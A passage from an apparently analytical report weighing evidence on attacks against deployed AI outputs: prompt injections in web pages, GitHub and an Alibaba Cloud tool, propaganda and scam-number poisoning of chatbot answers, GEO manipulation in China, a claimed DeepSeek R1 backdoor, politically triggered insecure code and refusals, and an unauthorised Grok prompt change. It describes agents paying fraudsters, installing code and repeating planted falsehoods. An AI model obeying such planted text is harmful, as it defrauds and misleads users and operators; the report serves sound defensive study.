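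This is far more careful work than a web page telling any machine that reads it to delete its files. Attackers have good reason to put more effort into GitHub, where anyone can write to an agent that may hold valuable credentials. However, security researchers may have made some of the 43. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that were clearly harmless but kept attempts to send data to collection services that researchers favour, because criminals can use those services too.

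They also found that hidden text aimed at AI more than doubled as a share of new posts in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. The breakdown by purpose shows that projects' notes to their own agents grew fivefold in the same period, so an increase in such text doesn't necessarily mean an increase in attacks.

The best evidence of ordinary crime on the open web comes from the security firm Zscaler, which reported two campaigns in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the first, which used a fake documentation page for a programming library. The page told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to a cryptocurrency wallet. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.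 In both campaigns, the attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages. Their method was much the same as that of the fraudster who used a false help page in the haulage example.

### Whether any of it worked

These searches provide strong evidence on the first of the five questions, whether somebody planted something. They provide very little on the next two, whether a deployed model took in the text and whether its outputs changed, because someone scanning the web doesn't have the operators' logs. Researchers have instead given the planted text to models of their own.

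Khodayari and Acharya took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received a page as plain text with all its formatting removed. The formatting probably helps a model to recognise a hidden passage. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

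Summarising a page is a mild test because the model has no tools and can't pay anyone. Zscaler used an agent that could make payments. According to Mascellino, 4 of the 26 models it tried made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two other models rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but none did when they could compare it with the real site. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, one small, fast model carried out 19% of the GitHub attacks.

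The user's own instructions can also make a large difference. Andrews found that Claude models running in Anthropic's programming tool ignored planted headers by default but obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user told them to follow the site's directions. The test was small, but it suggests that a model's overall success rate is a poor guide to the risk at a particular company, because users there may write more or less trusting prompts.

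Even a 1% success rate could be profitable when a page costs almost nothing to publish. If 1,000 agents read the page, ten might follow its instructions. But if those agents are copies of the same model doing similar tasks, they could all ignore it. Nobody knows how many agents visited Zscaler's fake pages.

A successful laboratory test can also be misreported as a real loss. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that Zscaler's two campaigns resulted in financial losses. The site labels that summary as AI-generated. The successful payments in Mascellino's account took place in Zscaler's own sandbox, a closed test environment, so the entry isn't good evidence that anyone lost money.

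There is better evidence that deployed agents act on what they read. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that documentation on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many visiting AI agents installed automatically. An injection relies on this behaviour. But documentation can point to dangerous code by mistake, so the installations alone don't show that an attacker planted the references.

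### Who plants the text

The searches provide almost no evidence of who was responsible. Khodayari and Acharya attribute 81% of the injections in Common Crawl to the site's own operator, and most of the rest to material posted by others, such as job advertisements. Of the affected pages they could find in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection. Criminals tend to abandon their websites quickly, so these injections look more like the work of bloggers and businesses who added a line to their pages and left it there.

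Zscaler got further than most in tracing injections to their source. SC Media reports that the firm linked the payment scam to a GitHub account with ten repositories, all tied to malicious sites that targeted AI agents. Some of these sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The shared account is reasonable evidence that one person or group was behind the sites, but an account name doesn't identify anyone. None of the scans traces an injection to a government. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for the technique.

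The most clearly identified source of planted instructions is a company, Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026, a developer posted on the Chinese forum V2EX that the company's official command-line tool had begun to return errors after about an hour of normal use. The Hacker News reports that some of the tool's replies contained 7,153 bytes of English text written for the AI agent running it. The text asked for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions, none of which the developer's cloud queries required.

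The developer checked whether someone had tampered with the connection. The replies came with a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and they also appeared in a different program if it identified itself as the official tool. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the replies. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said a high rate of requests from an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure, and that it would use the details only for security. A high request rate doesn't explain why the developer could trigger the prompt with a single request.

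There is no sign that any agent handed over the data, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any. The prompts still meet the definition of an attack on model outputs, because the company tried to make its customers' agents disclose information that it could have asked the customers for. They also meet Nakibly and Babo's definition, which depends on whose interests the text works against, regardless of who wrote it. None of the web scans would have caught this case, because the text appeared only in replies to the company's own software tool.

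Alibaba Cloud's explanation may well be true. Cloud companies have to deal with automated abuse, and asking a suspicious program to identify itself is a plausible, if intrusive, response. But if the same request had appeared on an anonymous web page, an investigator could easily have taken it for a spy's attempt to collect information before a break-in.

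## Tests of chatbot answers for planted falsehoods

Auditors put questions to deployed chatbots, collect the false answers, and try to trace each falsehood to a published source. Unlike people who scan the web for planted text, they can see what a chatbot tells people, but they usually have to infer how the falsehood got into the answer.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected source of planted falsehoods is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian news sites that Hershkovitz cites as a case of poisoning. The sites republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. In 2024 they published more than 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports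 that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

The operators publish a great deal but have few readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the operators seemed to be writing for chatbots rather than people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group calls this LLM grooming, and Mind Matters quotes its definition as the "mass-production and duplication of false narratives online" to manipulate what language models say.

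The operators do try to make the sites easy for machines to find. Riddle Russia says they optimise the pages aggressively for search engines, and that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, has documented a systematic effort to insert links to the sites into Wikipedia. Such links make a site look more authoritative to a crawler. But website owners used both techniques long before chatbots existed, and Russian propagandists have another reason to publish in bulk. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets. Three million articles would look impressive to funders even if none of them affected a model.

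NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether the propaganda was reaching chatbots' answers by asking ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, about 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. In March 2025 it reported that a third of the answers repeated the false story. The Alliance for Securing Democracy seems to say that the chatbots also repeated at least 207 provably false claims, but an audit of 15 stories can't have shown that, so 207 is presumably the number of false claims on the network's sites.

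The 33% doesn't measure the network's own effect either. Pravda publishes nothing original, so a chatbot could have picked up any of the 15 stories from the state broadcaster or influencer that published it first. To isolate that effect, an auditor would also need to test similar false stories that Pravda had never carried. If chatbots repeated a third of those as well, Pravda would have made no difference.

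### A second audit with a much lower rate

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked from Manchester and from Bern, in case the answers depended on location, and repeated everything four times because chatbots vary:

- 13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repetitions = 416 answers

For each question, the researchers requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links. They read every answer and recorded whether it confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), but just four of those answers used the link to support the claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation. The rest failed more mildly, by presenting Pravda as one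 side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, where reliable sources are scarce. The pattern of Pravda links fits this:

- three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine: 0 links in 96 answers
- five questions from NewsGuard's audit: 14 links in 160 answers (9%)
- five narrow questions modelled on particular Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia: 20 links in 160 answers (12.5%)

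A chatbot's search finds Reuters and the BBC when they have covered a subject, but hardly any reputable outlet has written about 13 laboratories that do not exist, so the search finds Pravda. Fact-checkers can also fill such gaps in coverage. The study's supplement, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda links for NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In a small test in November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot called that story false and linked to fact-checkers.

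### How the questions set the rate

Auditors will find almost no Pravda links if they ask only broad questions, but quite a few if they ask only narrow ones. Neither result measures how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because that depends on their questions. Only the chatbot companies know what users ask, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregated usage data.

The choice of subjects can't account for the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would be only 21 out of 160, or 13%. Some of the difference may come from the other ten stories and the six other chatbots, and wording and scoring probably matter too. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard designed prompts to get past safety filters, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged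 the claim as disinformation. They also say it didn't publish all its questions or scoring rules, so nobody else can rescore the answers.

The results of a 2026 audit of shopping advice also depended on the questions asked. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, and whether those brands shipped abroad or had regional websites. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* ("ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to fake shops") (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers. Some included sites that impersonated a retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knock-offs. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57%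 recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

The chatbots did worse on questions about smaller brands and regional websites. If a brand has no Norwegian site, the only site claiming to be its "official Norwegian store" may be fake. Podqi's figure would have been lower if it had asked only for the main websites of famous brands, and higher if it had asked only for the regional sites of small ones.

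### Grooming and data voids are compatible

Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. That test seems too demanding, because it would require a propaganda network to outrank the world's major news organisations on the war in Ukraine. A less ambitious groomer could target only the subjects those organisations ignore. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes data voids as places that hostile states may be trying to exploit.

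The researchers argue that Pravda is not targeting voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas someone targeting voids would concentrate on obscure stories. But a network that publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them.

Propaganda can also get into a chatbot's answers without anyone targeting chatbots. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate grooming from the "laundered" stories of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads its fabrications through so many outlets that they eventually appear in search results. Answers that repeat these stories look the same as answers produced by grooming.

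The second audit is good evidence that Pravda's effect was small in spring 2025 and mostly limited to obscure questions. It is weaker evidence about intent, and its 416 answers are not enough to support the words "not manipulation" in the subtitle.

### Absorbed in training or found by a search

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's weights or through a web search run to answer the question. People who write about grooming often don't distinguish between the two. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states as fact that Pravda's articles end up in the training data of major chatbots. That may well be true, but a false answer from a chatbot with web access doesn't show it. The difference matters because an operator can block a website in an afternoon but can't remove a falsehood from the weights.

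In Alyukov and colleagues' study, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, Grok gave the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Yet the study cites a 2024 news report that Copilot had adopted GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. If the two products were still running similar versions, the difference between them probably came from how each one searched the web, which suggests that the links came from retrieval.

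The false answers are harder to explain. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda. It might have read a Pravda page without listing it, learned the claim in training, or guessed "yes". Its answers to the same question disagreed 17% of the time, compared with 3% or 4% for the other chatbots. That inconsistency looks more like guessing than a well-learned falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the models were making things up, partly because several chatbots confirmed the same false claims. But when the only choices are yes and no, two chatbots can easily make the same mistake independently.

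A test that separated the two routes would go roughly like this:

1. Pick a false story with a detail that appears only on the planted pages, such as a mistranslated name.
2. Ask one version of a model about the story many times with web search switched off. If the detail appears, it came from the weights.
3. Ask again with search switched on, and record every page the system fetches.
4. Repeat the search with the planted sites blocked. If the detail disappears, those sites supplied it.
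5. Ask about similar false stories that nobody has ever published, to see how often the model agrees with anything it hears.

The odd detail is especially important for Pravda, because the network copies from others. Without it, a positive result in step 2 would show only that the model had learned the story somewhere, possibly from a Russian state broadcaster. Testers would also have to use the versions of the models sold to software developers, which let testers control the search tool. Alyukov and colleagues used ordinary chat pages, which offer less control, because they wanted to see what ordinary users get.

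Dates are a cheaper check, because a story that first appeared after training ended can't have come from the weights.

### Dark Sourcery and the false phone numbers

The fraudster in the haulage example has many real counterparts. In September 2026 Vigilance Security reported a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which criminals publish many forged posts, PDFs, reviews and customer-support pages that give their own phone number as that of a well-known company. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) says that thousands of new posts appear every day, many on government and university websites, and that the criminals disguise the phone numbers so that AI systems can read them but filters miss them. Removing a post may not help, because archived copies stay online.

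For example, a traveller asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overview (the AI summary above its search results) how to change a Lufthansa ticket. The system searches the web, finds several pages that list the same phone number, and gives it to the traveller, who rings and reaches a professional-sounding call centre. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) ("Israeli experts"), the operator offers to make the change, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would.

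The three researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, built a system that has detected attacks by criminals on 374 brands, including Delta, Emirates, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. Chatbots did not necessarily give out false numbers for all of these brands, and NEWSru.co.il says only that they may do so in some cases.

A wrong number alone would be poor evidence of an attack, since chatbots get phone numbers wrong anyway. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, gives the ordinary error rate in its title. But a model that gets a number wrong by accident will produce an old one or a stranger's landline. It is very unlikely to produce a working line where somebody answers as Lufthansa, and Globes prints a screenshot that it identifies as a spoof Lufthansa call centre. If the same number also appears on a forged support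 page, an accidental error is an unlikely explanation. Investigators seldom have such specific evidence in cases of political propaganda.

When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that misleading AI answers fall outside its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That is an odd reason to close a report, since a tester can ask the same question a hundred times and count the false numbers. But because answers vary, a few screenshots can't show how common the problem is, and neither news report gives a rate. The researchers also contacted some of the impersonated firms, and most replied that they weren't responsible because nobody had broken into their systems.

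### What is known about victims

Globes and NEWSru.co.il describe what happens to callers, but neither names a victim or gives total losses. An earlier entry in the OECD's incident database, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), says that scammers defrauded users through false phone numbers in Google's and OpenAI's answers. The site labels the summary as AI-generated, as it does for the entry on Zscaler's fake pages.

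Tech Edition (2025) describes a more concrete case, in which a 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a call centre for the food delivery service Swiggy. Swiggy has no customer helpline, so a search can't return a genuine number alongside the false ones. But the article doesn't establish whether the man took the number from an AI answer or an ordinary search result.

It seems very likely that some people have lost money through AI answers. Criminals wouldn't keep publishing thousands of posts a day and paying people to answer phones if nobody called. But this doesn't show how many of the callers came from chatbots, because the same posts also catch people who use ordinary web search.

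That overlap also makes it hard to say when attacks on AI began. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025) described more than 150 fake support pages for 14 airlines as search engine poisoning that could also affect AI-enhanced results. Two months later, the security firm Aurascape (2025) announced what it believed was the first real campaign to make AI systems recommend scam airline phone numbers. The research firm Graphika found scammers targeting people who are trying to report a fraud and are therefore already upset and in a hurry. All these scams use an old trick that now reaches AI systems. The Dark Sourcery researchers say that the criminals they studied deliberately write for AI systems, so the campaign meets the definition of an attack on model outputs. A fraudster who thought only about Google's list of links would be a more doubtful case.

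### The trade in planted answers in China

Marketers call the legal version of this work generative engine optimisation, or GEO, which means writing online material so that AI systems are likely to find and cite it. In March 2026 the annual consumer-rights programme of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV included a segment on sellers who abuse GEO. CCTV's international sister channel, CGTN (2026), reported that companies could pay to have almost any product appear prominently in the answers of major models.

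For the programme, an industry insider invented a wristband called the Apollo-9. Its advertised features were deliberate nonsense, including "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). He used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping platform (China Media Project, 2026). The program generated more than ten fake articles about the wristband, and within days two AI models were ranking it highly.

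The Apollo-9 case is unusually clean evidence that planted text can change a deployed chatbot's answers, because the product didn't exist and the models had no other source for the claims. The falsehood must have reached them through web search, since developers don't retrain models within days of an article's appearance. The correction was just as fast. Aritang, a blogger, reports that after the broadcast the models correctly described the Apollo-9 as the fake from the television programme. Their answers changed because news about the hoax had displaced the planted text. They hadn't become better at detecting falsehoods, since a video-maker fooled them with another invented product the day after the broadcast.

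However, an invented product is an ideal data void, and ten articles were enough because no others existed. Ten planted articles about a popular phone would presumably have much less effect, since they would compete with thousands of genuine reviews.

Several accounts misdescribe how the manipulation works. It relied on ordinary-looking articles, not the hidden instructions that China Media Project refers to or the backdoors mentioned in the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*. Caixin Global (2026) cites the laboratory finding about 250 poisoned documents, but that finding concerns training, and most of the Chinese trade works through search.

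A senior figure in the generative engine optimization (GEO) business told Caixin Global that listed companies now meet with their publicity firms and GEO vendors before announcing results, according to Caixin's AI-generated summary of its investigation. The vendors check what AI models currently tell investors, write articles that favour the company's version, and publish them where the models are likely to look. The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter, and clients use it to bury bad news and plant damaging material about competitors. Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the company's earnings will see the tailored version.

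That percentage is a sales claim that no independent test supports. But a client can easily check whether the service works by asking the chatbots, whereas the share-trading criminal whom Banerjee and Aarne imagined would have to wait for the next training run to find out. Neither the client nor the criminal can tell how many investors will act on the biased answer.

Some of this trade is just advertising, but a company that invents facts about a rival so that an AI will repeat them is attacking the model's outputs. Zhao Binghao, a law professor quoted by Caixin Global, says Chinese advertising and competition law predates the technology and doesn't clearly define the abuse or assign liability.

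### A few words in a comment

GEO vendors write whole articles, but much less text can be enough to poison an answer. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University studied which sources agents use when they run many searches and combine the results into a long answer, and whether an outsider could poison those sources.

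Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How do you fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?") that sites where anybody can post, such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, appeared in about half of all queries and received almost a quarter of the links. The agents tended to favour text that resembled the user's question and gave little weight to who had written it. A short phrase that echoes a popular question can therefore influence the answers to a group of similar questions.

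The researchers collected real Reddit discussions and altered them on the way to the agent instead of posting on Reddit, so that no other user would see the planted words. In one test, they added a short promotion for a restaurant to a thread about food near Austin, and the model recommended the restaurant. In another, an invented dating app appeared in the answer.

This design protects the public, but it doesn't test whether a real attacker's comment would survive Reddit's moderators and reach the agent without help. Moderators already remove posts that brands have planted for AI systems to find, though a few words inside a normal comment are harder to spot than a long advertisement. Antipov's account gives examples but no success rate, so the attacker's chances are unclear.

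Other experiments suggest that the missing step isn't always difficult. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. He had made the claim up, and presumably nobody had published anything to contradict it.

The Cornell paper also cites Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions led to user-generated content. If that figure is right, a propagandist might influence these answers more by posting a few well-placed comments than by running 150 websites that few people visit.

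### States and criminals compared

Measured against the five questions, the evidence in these cases looks like this:

| Case | Did someone plant it? | Did a deployed model take it in? | Did answers change? | Did it serve an attack? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Yes | Through search, yes; in training, unknown | Perhaps in a few cases | It serves propaganda; aiming at chatbots is an inference | A pro-Kremlin network based in Moscow |
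| Dark Sourcery | Yes | Yes | Yes, at an unknown rate | Yes, fraud | Unknown |
| Fake shops in Podqi's audit | Yes, perhaps only for human shoppers | Yes | Yes, in 4% to 15% of answers | Fraud in many cases; aiming at chatbots is unproven | Unknown |
| Apollo-9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a demonstration | An insider working with CCTV |
| Answers for Chinese investors | Yes, according to a vendor | Probably | Vendors say so | Yes, where the content is false | Unnamed companies and vendors |
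| Cornell experiments | Only in transit | Yes, in a closed test | Yes | No, research | The researchers |

The evidence on criminals is better than the evidence on Pravda for the two most important questions, whether outputs changed and whether the change served an attack. An investigator can ring a false phone number, which has one owner and one purpose, whereas a false story about Ukraine may have passed through dozens of outlets before a chatbot repeats it. A chatbot can also confirm such a story by mistake. The best-supported findings about Pravda are that somebody planted the material and that the network is pro-Kremlin. The evidence on Dark Sourcery is weaker on who was responsible, since nobody has publicly named the people behind the call centres. They may be easier to find than most online attackers, because they have to rent phone lines and collect payments.

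Criminals also have an easier task than governments. They need only a few callers, and they can try again if a chatbot doesn't repeat their phone number. A government trying to change how a country sees a war must reach many people on subjects that the world's press covers every day, where planted pages are least effective.

This evidence doesn't show that governments are bad at planting falsehoods in chatbot answers. Pravda is a crude operation, and a state could use the criminals' methods to plant something narrower, such as a false emergency number or a smear against an obscure official. Auditors would probably miss it. Both audits of Russian propaganda began with stories that researchers had already identified as false, so they could only measure known campaigns.

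## Suspected alterations of deployed models

Unlike a planted web page, a change to a model's weights or standing instructions can affect answers that don't involve a web search. Since early 2025, researchers and users have suspected such changes in several released models. The case that Banerjee and Aarne present as an established attack has some of the weakest evidence.

### DeepSeek R1 and the jailbreak repository

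Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, publishes jailbreaks, including a GitHub repository that covered more than 25 models. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, dropped its restrictions in response to a short prompt that referred to Pliny's work. They said the model had no live internet connection and the prompt worked only because DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

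Their account contains the prompt and a theory of why it worked, but no record of R1's training data, no success rate, and no test of the same prompt without the reference to Pliny. Under the heading "Confirmation", Figueroa cites one of his own tweets and argues that the prompt's success proves that the training data contained the jailbreaks. But the prompt's success proves only that R1 broke its rules, which could have happened for other reasons.

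R1 might have looked the material up. At about the same time, Pliny announced a similar trick against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max and said it used the model's search tool to fetch text he had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks told The Stack, a technology news site, that he would classify this as indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories. The prompt for R1 also asks the model to do research, which is an odd request if it can't search. The only evidence against retrieval is the statement that R1 was offline. Anyone could check this by downloading R1's weights and running them on a computer with no network connection, but Figueroa and Pliny don't describe doing so.

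Even if R1 was offline, an ordinary jailbreak could explain the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's most secure model, a later version of R1, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. If Pliny's prompt worked as well as that technique, R1 would have complied 94% of the time without any poisoning. Even if poisoning guaranteed success, a success would then be only about 1.06 times (1/0.94) as likely with poisoning as without it, so seeing one would barely change the odds that R1 was poisoned. The true ratio may well be higher, though nobody measured it, because such a short prompt might do worse than the common technique on a model whose training data didn't mention Pliny.

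A third possibility is that R1 learned about Pliny in training, as it did about other people with a large following. It could then perhaps write answers in the style of a famous jailbreaker, much as a model can write a sonnet in the style of Shakespeare. Training would be part of the cause, but calling the result a backdoor would be a stretch. Testers could compare how R1 responds to Pliny's name, to an invented name, and to the names of other people who publish jailbreaks elsewhere.

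The first and last of the five questions can be answered confidently, because Pliny put the repository online under his own pseudonym. DeepSeek's crawlers plausibly collected it, but no one has proven that it changed R1's behaviour. The effect appears only when a user types the prompt, so the purpose is closer to jailbreaking than to attacking model outputs.

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing Figueroa and Pliny's own account. Their claim that such attacks are already happening depends on this example, though their wider argument doesn't.

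### Flawed code for Tibet

The security firm CrowdStrike studied a different oddity in the same model, and measured it much more carefully. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), published that November, its researchers describe running the full version of R1 themselves, so that no filter in DeepSeek's own app could influence the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. In the system prompt they varied a phrase saying whom the code was for, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The phrase had nothing to do with the task:

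- 50 tasks × 121 versions of the phrase × 5 repetitions = 30,250 answers

Another language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A human graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added wording, political or otherwise, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight percentage points in absolute terms. R1 gave 250 answers for each wording, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate.

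Taken alone, the Tibet gap could be luck. Even if the wording made no difference, about six of the roughly 120 versions would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance when compared with the baseline. CrowdStrike says that several versions passed, but not how many or whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to less secure code, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same tendencies, often more strongly. It would still help to know whether the grading model's input included the political words, since that model might have biases of its own.

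R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In its written reasoning, R1 often planned the code in detail, sometimes noting that the group was sensitive, and then flatly refused. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so the refusals must have come from training.

gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* reports that several approaches failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's main finding, including a much more explicit prompt about a company promoting Falun Gong. This is limited evidence against the finding, because in one experiment the grader judged about 85% of R1's code vulnerable before politics was mentioned, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the answers at first suspected the grader was wrong, then agreed that the code was that bad. gersonkroiz's team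 had no security background and had to guess at details CrowdStrike hadn't published, so its tasks or its standard for "vulnerable" may have been quite different from CrowdStrike's.

The official American evaluation doesn't settle the matter either, since its published summary includes no test of whether political subjects affect code. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. The summary also quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in the result, though that is no reason to doubt the measurements.

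### A backdoor or a side effect?

A Chinese intelligence service would presumably like a way into software that Uyghur and Tibetan groups use. If someone had trained R1 to write flawed code for those groups, a tester might see roughly what CrowdStrike found. CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely, though it says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have had an unintended effect. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A model that learns to treat Falun Gong as bad might then behave badly in general when the name comes up, including when it writes code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of spillover from a narrow lesson to unrelated behaviour.

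The side effect seems much more likely than a backdoor, partly because the change was small. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes a deliberate attack that produced vulnerable code in 90.9% of answers with the trigger and 5.8% without it, for one type of flaw. R1's rate rose from 19% to 27.2%. A careful saboteur might want a small increase, as the spies in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 story do, but wouldn't also have the model refuse nearly half of all requests from one of the target groups, because the refusals would draw testers' attention to the subjects the saboteur wants them to ignore.

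The flaws also look more like carelessness than design. In one example, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely, and produced something that wasn't valid PHP, the programming language it was supposed to use. The code wouldn't run, so a spy would gain nothing from it. In another, a website for a Uyghur community had a working administrator page that anyone could open. A backdoor would be easier to believe if the same subtle gap had recurred in otherwise good code.

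Irrelevant words can also change the output of a coding model that nobody has poisoned. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a large model that correctly summarised a piece of code as closing an item, but said the code opened a project after researchers changed one name in it. The researchers call such words natural backdoors. In *NameTrap* (2026), researchers steered coding agents towards insecure code using only variable names, with an average success rate of 22.3%. The rate rose to 27.7% when they wrote the requests in Traditional Chinese. Names chosen for one model often worked on another, which suggests a general weakness in how models read code.

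OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated summary from September and one of the first reports of CrowdStrike's work, lists the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code. Developers everywhere train models to be wary of the Islamic State. If R1 treats it much like Falun Gong, the cause is probably general disapproval of such groups, which makes a plot against Beijing's opponents a less likely explanation.

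CrowdStrike didn't test its explanation. One test would be to give an unrelated public model the same kind of political training, with no code in it, and check whether the model then wrote worse code for the same groups. The evidence so far suggests that R1's outputs vary modestly with the subject. There is no sign that anyone intended to weaken the code, though a Tibetan bank that used R1 would have the flaws either way.

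### An unauthorised instruction at xAI

After Grok posted replies about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI admitted that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company investigated and reversed the change. It also said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

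This is good evidence on the first three of the five questions. Somebody changed the instructions, the deployed model received them, and its answers changed. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that the strange replies lasted only a few hours. They stopped without any retraining, so the weights were probably not the cause. Whoever made the change needed only access to the text of the instructions and a way past one check.

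The last two questions depend on whether the change was unauthorised. If an employee acted alone to make xAI's system produce text the company didn't want, the change was an attack on the system's outputs, but if a manager approved it, it was an editorial decision, however bad. Outsiders have only xAI's statement that it was unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

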